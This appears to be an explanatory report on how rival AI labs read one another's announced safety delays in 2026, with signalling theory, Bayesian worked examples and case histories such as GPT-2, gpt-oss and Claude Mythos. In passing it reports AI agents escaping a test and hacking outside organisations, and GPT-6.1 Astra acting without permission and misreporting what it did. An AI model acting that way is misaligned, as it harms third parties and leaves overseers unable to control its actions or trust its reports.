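# How competing AI labs read one another's safety delays

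## What is a safety delay, and why do rival AI labs watch for one?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time for security and alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intentions) and that no incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

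A competitor can't tell from the announcement alone why Anthropic delayed its model. Anthropic might have found a real danger, or it might have run into technical trouble and picked the more flattering explanation. It might also simply benefit from looking careful. Without knowing the reason, the competitor still has to decide what to do about its own next model.

A safety delay is any postponement of training, internal use or release that a developer attributes to safety testing, security or alignment. A delay attributed to safety counts even if it has another cause, and rivals still have to interpret it. These rivals are the frontier developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced several safety delays in the second half of 2026.

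### Where a delay can fall

Readers easily lose track of what a company has delayed. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that Anthropic had moved the first stage of training from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the same six-week delay as a delay to the model's public release. Amodei had mentioned postponed releases and a limit on employees' use of one model, but as separate decisions.

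In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. A finer division is more useful for interpreting delays, because research includes two kinds of training as well as testing, and external deployment may begin with a few chosen customers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns general patterns from very large quantities of text and other data. Outsiders can see a company build data centres and buy chips, but they cannot see which job the chips are running. A postponed run probably wouldn't show up as idle machines either, because the developer usually has other work for them. Competitors know about the move from November to January because Amodei told them.

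In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI paused part of this work in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause covered its latest models intended for deployment and lasted two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). All of this information came from OpenAI. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August but didn't tell reporters until 1 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, so a competitor relying on its last public statement would have thought for four days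 that the run was still on hold. A "pause" can also cover only part of a model's training. OpenAI wrote in August that some training of Astra, then its next flagship model, already met its new security rules, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused.

Developers test what a model can do and how it behaves, both during training and afterwards. Outsiders may learn the conclusion well before they see the evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous models. The company had also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing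 cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave fuller results on 3 September. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model, and this one included alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. For nearly four weeks, competitors had little evidence to check OpenAI's conclusion against. If a developer shelves a model, competitors may never see its system card.

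Internal deployment, when a developer's own staff use a model before its public release, is even harder to follow. The Astra system card has less than a page on it, compared with a 28-page chapter on how reliably monitors can detect the model's misbehaviour. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had limited the internal use of "a frontier model", but the passage CyberScoop quoted doesn't include the model's name or any dates. Developers have safety reasons to delay internal deployment. OpenAI has argued that a model with advanced hacking skills could also cause harm during internal development by taking unauthorised actions, even without a malicious user.

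Internal use also creates a deployment lag, the time between a developer reaching a capability and its rivals being able to observe it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who judged OpenAI's abilities by Astra that week underestimated them.

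A restricted release limits a finished model, or its most dangerous functions, to selected users. OpenAI chose this for Astra's strongest hacking functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Competitors can read the system card, test the version on general sale and follow customers' reports, but they depend mostly on OpenAI's own description of the restricted functions.

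General release is the easiest stage for outsiders to observe, but they notice a missing launch only if they expected one. They learned that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for communicating its actions. Anthropic's delay of the first version of Claude had no such coverage. Amodei later told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.

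Public claims can also be hard to reconcile with a lab's release dates. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A CNN report, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, pointed out that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. Both statements can be true if the pause was very recent or applied to models that outsiders had not heard of.

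The delays that are hardest for outsiders to see may matter most to the race. A late start to pretraining tends to push back everything that follows. When a launch is late, the developer loses sales, but its staff can still use the finished model, including to help build the next one, unless the developer restricts internal use too.

### Why a competitor pays attention

Rival labs watch for safety delays partly because they may share the danger. They train their models in broadly similar ways, so a hazard found at one lab may also appear in another's next system. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Nine days later Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google had reported cases of their own by 18 September, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training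 company's latest AI model*. The order suggests that labs searched their records after a rival's admission, but the dates don't prove it, and Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper's inquiry. Even so, a lab that had treated the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's problem alone would have misjudged its own risk.

A delay may also reveal a competitor's strength or weakness. OpenAI held Astra back because the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In giving that reason, OpenAI was both warning of a danger and claiming to have built a very capable model. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a sign of weakness. The model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it within bounds. Any lab that wants its agents to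 work unsupervised for long stretches could learn from that difficulty, even without seeing the tests.

Rivals also watch for a delay because it gives them a chance to gain ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. A delay of that length may also matter more than it used to. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of work now produces roughly as much progress as twelve weeks did then, and a rival that keeps working through a delay gains more ground.

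Competition for staff gives labs another reason to watch for rivals' delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He claims those companies then take much more interest in the practice, and he calls the wider strategy a "Race to the Top". On this account, a delay is partly a message to competitors, who may lose recruits or customers if they ignore it. The evidence is Amodei's testimony about his own company and should be weighed as such.

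### The terms of the problem

A lab that announces a delay knows things about its capabilities, test results and motives that its rivals do not. It can describe them, but some descriptions are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing if the statement is false. Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety is close to cheap talk. It may be sincere, but a lab with quite different motives could have published the same sentence.

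A costly signal is an action that is evidence of a developer's motives because a developer with different motives would lose too much by copying it. Giving up six weeks in a close race looks like one. But a lab that was going to be late anyway, because its chips had not arrived or its data was not ready, loses nothing by calling the wait a safety measure. For a delay to be a costly signal, the lab must actually lose something by waiting, and a lab faking concern for safety must lose more than a sincere one.

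A competitor's prior is the probability it gives an explanation before hearing the news, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Someone who has long suspected that safety warnings are hype, or a bid for rules that would shut out competitors, starts with a low prior for real danger. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company attracts both accusations. How much the news should change such a sceptic's view depends on how much likelier it was under one explanation than under the others. If a lab would have made the same announcement whether it was worried about danger or merely behind schedule, the posterior should stay close to the prior.

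The competitor's next move depends on what it wants as well as what it believes, and game theory offers two simple models. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, even though both would rather hold back together than race. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, and it races out of fear of being left behind. Proof that a rival has really stopped therefore gives a lab an opportunity to gain an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma, but a reason to stop too in an assurance game.

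Public statements do not settle which model fits. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, Axios reported. His remark fits either game, because even in an assurance game the sides keep racing if they don't believe the other will hold back. Fudan University's summary of a report on a possible pause mechanism gives an argument closer to assurance: a lab that halts alone falls behind without making anyone safer, so a pause should be collective, conditional on others and verifiable. Verification alone helps only if the parties would rather stop together than exploit each other's stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Pacing means deliberately slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei advocates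 pacing but rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wants the whole field to coordinate on standards, but said that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

### Words, actions and private beliefs

Outsiders can rarely see what a lab's leaders privately concluded about a competitor's delay. They can read what its executives write about the delay and note when the lab releases its next model, but neither is a reliable guide to those conclusions.

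Executives have reasons to speak besides saying what they believe. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, complained in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in several states. Labs also change their formal commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, as Axios noted when OpenAI announced its own slowdown in August.

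Actions are harder to fake, but they can have several causes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just as the press was reporting a temporary slowdown at Anthropic. OpenAI had been preparing safeguards for Astra since at least early August, so the release date alone doesn't show whether it was taking advantage of the slowdown or would have released Astra then anyway. The reasons for a delay can be just as unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the labs closely, judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

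Commentators and insiders fill the silence with guesses. Over the weekend before Anthropic's November announcement, rumours circulated in the industry that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown or mistaken. A competitor could have read the delay as support for the rumours or believed Amodei's statement that no incident had caused it, but would have had little reason to say publicly which it believed.

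## What can a rival infer from an announced delay?

When a developer announces a safety delay, a rival lab has three main explanations to weigh. The developer may have found a real hazard, or have good reason to expect one in the model it is about to train. The model may be weak or late, or the developer may lack the computing power to run it. Or the developer may be using the delay to win publicity, reassure investors or bring about a law that suits it.

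The explanations for a delay can overlap. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of going ahead without permission was both a hazard and a defect that customers would have disliked. A rival can still compare the explanations, because each leads it to expect different timing, a different level of detail in the announcement and different behaviour from the developer afterwards.

### What each explanation predicts

A purely precautionary delay should begin before a risky step, as Anthropic's postponement of pretraining did. If the developer found a hazard, the announcement should instead follow a test result or an incident, and it will often come at a bad time for the company, since nobody can schedule a discovery. The developer should also be able to describe the hazard well enough for others to look for it. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* notes that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for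 Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills that it did not intend to release to the public. A lab hiding a weak model would have little reason to publish such lengthy test results. But a lack of detail is poor evidence that a lab is hiding a weak model, because a full account of how a model attacks computers could help attackers.

If a developer has found a real safety problem, a rival should see it make changes that it would not make for show, such as restricting its own staff's use of the model and letting the release date depend on the safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects alongside its November delay. It had already moved dozens of people, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Those teams would have built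 the next model, so the transfers fit a real concern better than a publicity exercise. They are weaker evidence against other trouble, such as a chip shortage, because a lab waiting for chips may have the same people to spare.

If a lab is delaying because its model is weak, it will probably announce the delay close to a deadline it was about to miss and say little about test results, which might show the weakness. The model will then probably come out late and disappoint, or never come out. A lab might also delay because it is short of computing power. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* opens with the analyst Doug O'Laughlin's January 2025 argument that economics would be the real limit on better models. On that view, a developer might hold back an excellent model because it could not afford to run it for everyone. The model should then appear when new data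 centres open, perhaps at a high price, with much the same safeguards as before.

A strategic delay would probably come near a funding round, a share listing or a vote on a bill. The announcement would describe the danger vividly, give few details of the tests and make a demand, while training and internal use continued. Some critics see Anthropic's record this way. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that one of the company's calls to slow down came three days after a call to go public, but it declines to claim that the warnings are marketing, because a timeline cannot show what people intended.

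Timing is weak evidence of motive for another reason. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and adds that the company is preparing a public listing. At a company doing that much business, almost any announcement, including one about a real hazard, will fall near some financial event. A policy demand is also weak evidence. Amodei called for new laws when he announced the November delay, but someone who sincerely feared the technology would probably have done the same.

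### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an announcement should change a rival's mind. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an open-minded rival starts with a probability of 0.2 that the developer has found a hazard, 0.6 that it is in trouble and 0.2 that it is seeking a strategic advantage. The rival also thinks the developer would announce a "safety delay" with probability 0.8 if it had found a hazard, 0.2 if it was in trouble (most late companies say nothing) and 0.5 if it was seeking a strategic advantage.

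Multiplying each prior by the matching chance of an announcement gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10, which sum to 0.38. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives the posteriors. The table repeats the calculation for a suspicious rival, whose prior for strategy is 0.5.

| Explanation | Chance of an announcement | Open-minded rival, before and after | Suspicious rival, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.42 | 0.1 → 0.20 |
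| Trouble | 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.32 | 0.4 → 0.20 |
| Strategy | 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.26 | 0.5 → 0.61 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The announcement roughly doubles the probability that each rival assigns to a real hazard. It also makes the suspicious rival more confident that the delay is strategic, because the announcement is mainly evidence against trouble, and some of the probability taken from trouble goes to strategy. Two labs can therefore reason correctly from the same statement and reach opposite conclusions about the most likely explanation.

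The result depends heavily on how often labs in trouble claim to be acting for safety. If they made that claim as often as labs that had found a hazard, with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, the open-minded rival's posterior probability of a hazard would be only 0.22, barely above its prior.

An outside check can change a rival's beliefs more than the announcement does. Suppose an evaluator who examines the model would confirm the hazard with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. A confirmation would raise the suspicious rival's probability that the hazard is real from 0.20 to about 0.69, and a failure to confirm would lower it to about 0.03. This works only if the evaluator is independent. If the rival thinks a friendly evaluator would confirm a false claim half the time, a confirmation raises the probability only to about 0.31.

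### Why a rival that believes the warning may press on

If the hazard is real, a rival's best first step is to test its own models for the same problem and tighten security around any that might have it. Testing is worthwhile even for a rival that doubts the warning. If the harm would be ten times as great as the burden of testing, a rival should test whenever it thinks the chance of finding and preventing that harm is more than one in ten.

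A rival that believes a warning of danger must still decide whether to slow down. As with Astra, the warning can also indicate that a competitor has a very capable model. The rival then has reason both to slow down because of the danger and to hurry because the competitor may be ahead.

Let *p* be the rival's probability that the hazard is real, *h* the harm it would avoid by slowing down if so, and *k* what it would ordinarily lose by slowing down. Let *a* be the extra loss from slowing down when the competitor really does have a powerful model. The rival gains from slowing down only if *p* × (*h* − *a*) is greater than *k*. If, for illustration, *h* is 5, *a* is 3 and *k* is 1, the rival should slow down when *p* is above 0.5. The open-minded rival, at 0.42, would continue, while the suspicious one would slow down after the outside check had raised its probability to 0.69. If *a* were 5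 or more, neither would gain from slowing down, however strong the evidence that the hazard was real.

A rival may also expect that if it stopped, other labs would carry on and it would only lose ground. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-maximising firms whose capabilities can outrun a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. Under some conditions in the model, the only equilibrium is for the firms to keep racing permanently. In that situation, convincing a firm that the danger is real is not enough to slow it down.

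If the rival doubts the safety warning and thinks the developer is in technical trouble, it can keep to its own schedule and try to win the developer's customers. It could also use the time for more testing, since it has less to fear from a stalled competitor, so disbelieving the warning might make it more careful. It should still ask whether its own next model will have the same trouble.

If the delay is strategic, the rival should respond by addressing the audience the developer is trying to win over. It might match a practice that recruits admire, or argue against a proposed rule that favours the developer. It has little reason to change its training plans. But the suspicious rival, whose posterior probability of a strategic delay is 0.61, still assigns a 0.20 probability to a real hazard, so a test that takes little effort remains worthwhile.

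### When a delay separates cautious labs from the rest

Whether an announced delay reveals anything about a lab's motives depends on whether labs with other motives would also find it worthwhile to announce one. The standard model of such signals comes from the economist Michael Spence. As *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises it, an employer cannot see how able job applicants are, but education can reveal their ability if it is so much harder for less able applicants that they don't get it just to appear able. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because different types behave differently. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave the same way, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

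Suppose, again only for illustration, that a lab that delays loses 10 units of ground to its rivals and gains 5 in goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators. A lab that doesn't care about the hazard would be 5 units worse off, so it keeps going. A cautious lab also values the safety work it gets done during the delay. If it values that work at 7, it gains 12 and loses 10, so it announces the delay, and a rival can infer that it is cautious. Now suppose that investors and legislators are watching closely and the goodwill is worth 11. The indifferent lab is now better off delaying too, so both kinds of lab announce a delay and a rival can't tell them apart.

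A long delay can help a rival rule out a strategic motive, but it does little to rule out problems that would have held up the release anyway, because a lab that was already late loses nothing extra by delaying. To rule out such problems, the rival needs evidence that the lab could have released the model. A restricted release provides some evidence, since the model must exist and work if selected customers are using it. The lab could still lack the computing power to serve everyone else.

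Real cases will usually be mixed. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), which presents a general model and doesn't deal with AI labs, includes an outcome called partial pooling, in which all senders of the better type use a signal and some of the others copy them. The worked example above is similar, since only some of the labs in trouble and some of the strategic labs claim a safety delay.

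Asking a developer about its motives reveals little, because it can give a reassuring answer whether or not that answer is true. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) adds that an executive's sincere statement of his own intentions may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that a developer could hardly send if its claim were false. A signal that is somewhat easier to fake can still be useful if sending it is burdensome, provided that honest developers can bear the burden.

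Rosenstock's account also suggests how safety delays could lose their meaning. Deception survives more easily where terms are vague and each departure from normal usage is small. A seller who puts two kilograms of rice in a five-kilogram bag will soon be caught, but one who sells by the "bushel" can give slightly less than usual with less risk. "Safety delay" is also a vague term, since it can mean anything from stopping a training run to moving a launch date. If recruits and investors reward safety delays, more labs will have reason to describe ordinary delays that way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

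Labs deal with one another repeatedly, which helps somewhat. Rosenstock cites earlier modelling in which players who had broken off cooperation could apologise. Cooperation could develop despite insincere apologies when apologising lowered the apologiser's payoff or was hard to fake. This required the same players to interact enough times, and some of them to be willing to risk trusting an apology.

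### Four kinds of costly signal

A rival should look at when a developer incurs losses from its restraint, and whether it would still incur them if it changed course. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses these two questions to distinguish four kinds of costly signal. The paper models states rather than developers. In the model, the United States tries to reassure an adversary that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy it. The adversary doesn't know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to start a preventive war before that power arrives.

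*Tying hands* means making a promise that would be damaging to break later. A lab could do this by publishing the conditions under which it will resume training, so that restarting early would hurt its reputation. In Patell and Guest's basic model, such a promise works if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain. Both types of state, aggressive or not, then make the promise and keep it. The adversary still doesn't know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. A lab's rival could likewise rely on a sufficiently binding pause without trusting the people who announced it.

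Pledges that a lab can rewrite are much weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and its new policy committed it only to matching competitors' safety efforts, The Next Web reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic made the change despite any harm to its reputation.

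*Sunk costs* are losses that the sender takes on immediately and cannot recover, such as the revenue a lab loses during a delay. Patell and Guest find that sunk costs cannot distinguish aggressive states from restrained ones in their model. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, because it plans to exploit its power afterwards, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept. The same problem arises between labs if a delay is meant to make rivals slow down, because a lab that secretly plans to race ahead would benefit most from their slowing down.

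*Instalment costs* fall later, and the sender pays them whatever it does. Once a lab has committed to keeping 100 engineers on safety work for a year, the cost is roughly of this kind. In the model, instalment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs, but the continued payments give a rival repeated chances to check whether the lab is still doing what it announced.

*Reducible costs* are costs the sender pays in advance and can recover through its later conduct. Patell and Guest's example is escrow, in which a third party holds money or other assets and returns them only if the sender keeps its promise. A lab might deposit money that it would forfeit by restarting training early. As with tying hands, both types will hold back if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from cheating. It is hard to decide when to return the deposit, because a dishonest lab could wait for the refund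 and then race.

The distinction between conditional and unconditional costs applies well to companies. A penalty for resuming training discourages a lab from doing so, whereas money it has already lost does not. Patell and Guest's pessimism about sunk costs applies less well, because it depends on a prize so large that the winner can ignore everyone else. A lab that gets ahead still has to deal with courts, customers, regulators and its own staff. A cautious lab also gets safety work out of a delay, which is why a sunk cost could separate the labs in the earlier example. But if a lab believed that a short lead would become permanent, its position would be closer to that of the state in the model. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to an actor that expects to become far more powerful.

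A lab can also make a first move that doesn't require it to reveal its capabilities or slow down. *Who Can Say No?* discusses one such move, disclosing a company's governance arrangements. Since a less cautious lab could easily do the same, the act of disclosing would reveal little about motives. A rival might still learn from the content who inside the company could stop a training run.

### A disputed example

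*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier applied the same four kinds of signal to AI. One of its case studies covers the release of language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by waiting until another company had released a similar product. The brief classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and concluded that giving it up made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

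Patell and Guest's model gives a reason to doubt that conclusion, because Anthropic could not recover the lost revenue whatever it did next. The brief's reading is more persuasive if the delay was mainly meant to avoid starting a race, since a lab that cared only about sales would then have had little to gain by waiting. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that companies can be hard to interpret, since not all signals are intentional and companies may think about costs differently from governments.

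The brief caused a dispute at the rival lab, OpenAI, where Toner was on the board at the time. By her account, reported in Fortune (2024), her conflict with Altman came to a head after the brief was published. According to The Decoder, which drew on reporting in *The New Yorker*, the confrontation was about the charge that OpenAI had fuelled AI hype. The confrontation therefore gives little evidence of whether Altman thought Anthropic's delay was sincere.

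Other critics point to what Anthropic did later. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as frontier models. If the claim is right, the first delay may have been sincere, but it was a poor predictor of what the company would do later.

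Patell and Guest use the term "type shift" for a sender later turning aggressive. In their model, an adversary that completely believes a signal will still refuse to rely on it if the chance of a type shift is greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the cost of acting now and *V* is the loss from misplaced trust. For a lab, *c* would be the cost of continuing to race and *V* the loss from holding back while the other developer pulled ahead. If *V* were ten times *c*, a rival would hold back only if it put the chance of a type shift at no more than one in ten.

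## How have rivals read decisions to hold back a finished model?

When a developer holds back a finished model, its rivals have more evidence to judge the decision by than when it postpones a training run. A few outsiders may already be using the model, and if the developer eventually releases it, anyone can compare it with the developer's warning about it. Few rival executives have commented publicly on particular decisions to hold back a model. Much of what looks like the industry's reaction came from bloggers, anonymous insiders and people posting on X.

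### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently, but declined to release the full version. Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the team that built it, according to the blog Tech Trenches. OpenAI feared disinformation and other misuse but didn't know how serious the danger was. Outsiders who wanted to judge the danger could try only smaller versions. OpenAI released the full model later that year, and it proved largely harmless.

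The computer scientist Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, remembers OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back a model as theatre, because OpenAI "never had anything on the line". The company had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little by waiting. The decision is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, but that doesn't show that its worry about the model was false. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether the decision was a marketing gimmick, but leans towards genuine concern. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the concern reasonable given how little OpenAI knew at the time.

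All three wrote in April 2026, seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, and none spoke for a rival lab. They returned to GPT-2 because Anthropic had just withheld Mythos. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm are likely to find later warnings less credible.

### OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025

On 11 July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would not release its open-weight model the following week as planned. Anyone can download and modify the weights of such a model, which are the numerical values that determine how it behaves. According to Gizmodo, Altman said OpenAI needed time for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas, and could not take the weights back once they were out. The argument makes sense whatever OpenAI's motives were. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after launch by adding a filter or withdrawing the model,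 which it can't do once others have downloaded the weights.

Outsiders could not see which tests remained or what earlier ones had found, and Altman gave no new date. On the same day, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with nearly a trillion parameters and strong coding skills. Some people online concluded that OpenAI was afraid of being outperformed. Another commentator, Yuchen Jin, called that theory "fun" but said he had heard that OpenAI's model was powerful and much smaller than Kimi K2, and that the company had discovered a big problem just before release. Gizmodo found no confirmation that Kimi K2 had caused the delay.

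Moonshot must have prepared its release before Altman's announcement, so the shared date doesn't show how Moonshot interpreted the delay. At most, it may help explain why OpenAI delayed.

OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the delay. The larger version had about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as Kimi K2, so Jin had been right about the size. In an accompanying paper, OpenAI reported that even when it deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, the model fell short of the company's "high" danger level. These tests fit the reason Altman had given. OpenAI could also have repaired a defect during those weeks, although 25 days would have been very little time to retrain the model from scratch.

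### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme to find and repair flaws in important software. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, only 11 organisations had access, while Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts the number at roughly 50.

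Anthropic gave a much more specific reason for holding back Mythos than OpenAI had given for its own decision in 2019. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most outsiders could not test that claim directly. Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for it, but he had reasons to believe it. The company had publicly identified numerous bugs and secured the cooperation of some of the world's largest technology firms, and he thought a bluff would quickly have backfired.

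Google, a direct competitor, was one of those firms, so it had some access to the model and could compare it with the warning. It hasn't said publicly what it concluded. Its participation is weak evidence that it took the danger seriously, since a rival might want early access to Anthropic's best model for other reasons.

Altman responded later in April, on the *Core Memory* podcast. He accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing and compared it to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million. He added that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. He was not a detached observer, since in the same interview he suggested that Anthropic's way of talking about OpenAI was partly to blame for a recent attack on his home.

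Altman questioned Anthropic's motives, but in the remarks HotNews.ro relays, he did not deny that Mythos could do what the company claimed. He accepted that some safety concerns would be legitimate and that developers would need to release some very dangerous models differently, though he said OpenAI would lean towards broader access.

OpenAI's plans were closer to Anthropic's than Altman's tone implied. Big Technology reported that same month that OpenAI was developing a separate cybersecurity product and also intended to limit it to a small group of partners. OpenAI may have believed models with these skills were dangerous, or may have noticed how much attention Mythos had attracted. Big Technology asks whether calling a model the "most dangerous" has become a new way of signalling that it is the "most powerful".

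The same newsletter raises the possibility that Anthropic talked of danger to hide a shortage of computing power. That is plausible, because Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and larger models are generally more expensive to run. But if computing power had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would probably have released the model later with much the same safeguards. Instead, on 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict protections. Fable 5's biology filter passes requests it flags as risky to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that this would frustrate many legitimate researchers. At the same time, it gave a small number of cyber-defence and infrastructure partners Mythos 5, with some of the restrictions removed. These differences support the safety explanation, although Anthropic could also have been short of computing power.

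Tech Trenches is more hostile, arguing that each of Anthropic's 2026 warnings fell close to a product launch or a financing event. The blogger concedes that this doesn't prove anyone chose the dates, and his chronology lists no share filing or funding round beside the April announcement of Mythos. It does record that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, which suggests that a restricted release can fail to control who uses a model.

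### Did the Mythos hold cost Anthropic its lead?

In a post on X on 21 October 2026, Amodei gave a rough estimate of the lead Anthropic had lost by holding back Mythos. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. On Mythos he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). He gave no figure for lost revenue or harm avoided, as 凤凰网 noted in a Chinese commentary on the post, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

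Amodei said the hold ran from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June. The start date fits a passage from the Mythos system card, quoted in the forum series *joanv's shortform*, that gives 24 February as the day Anthropic's staff first received an early version.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and gives partners access |
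| 8 April | Meta releases Muse Spark |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
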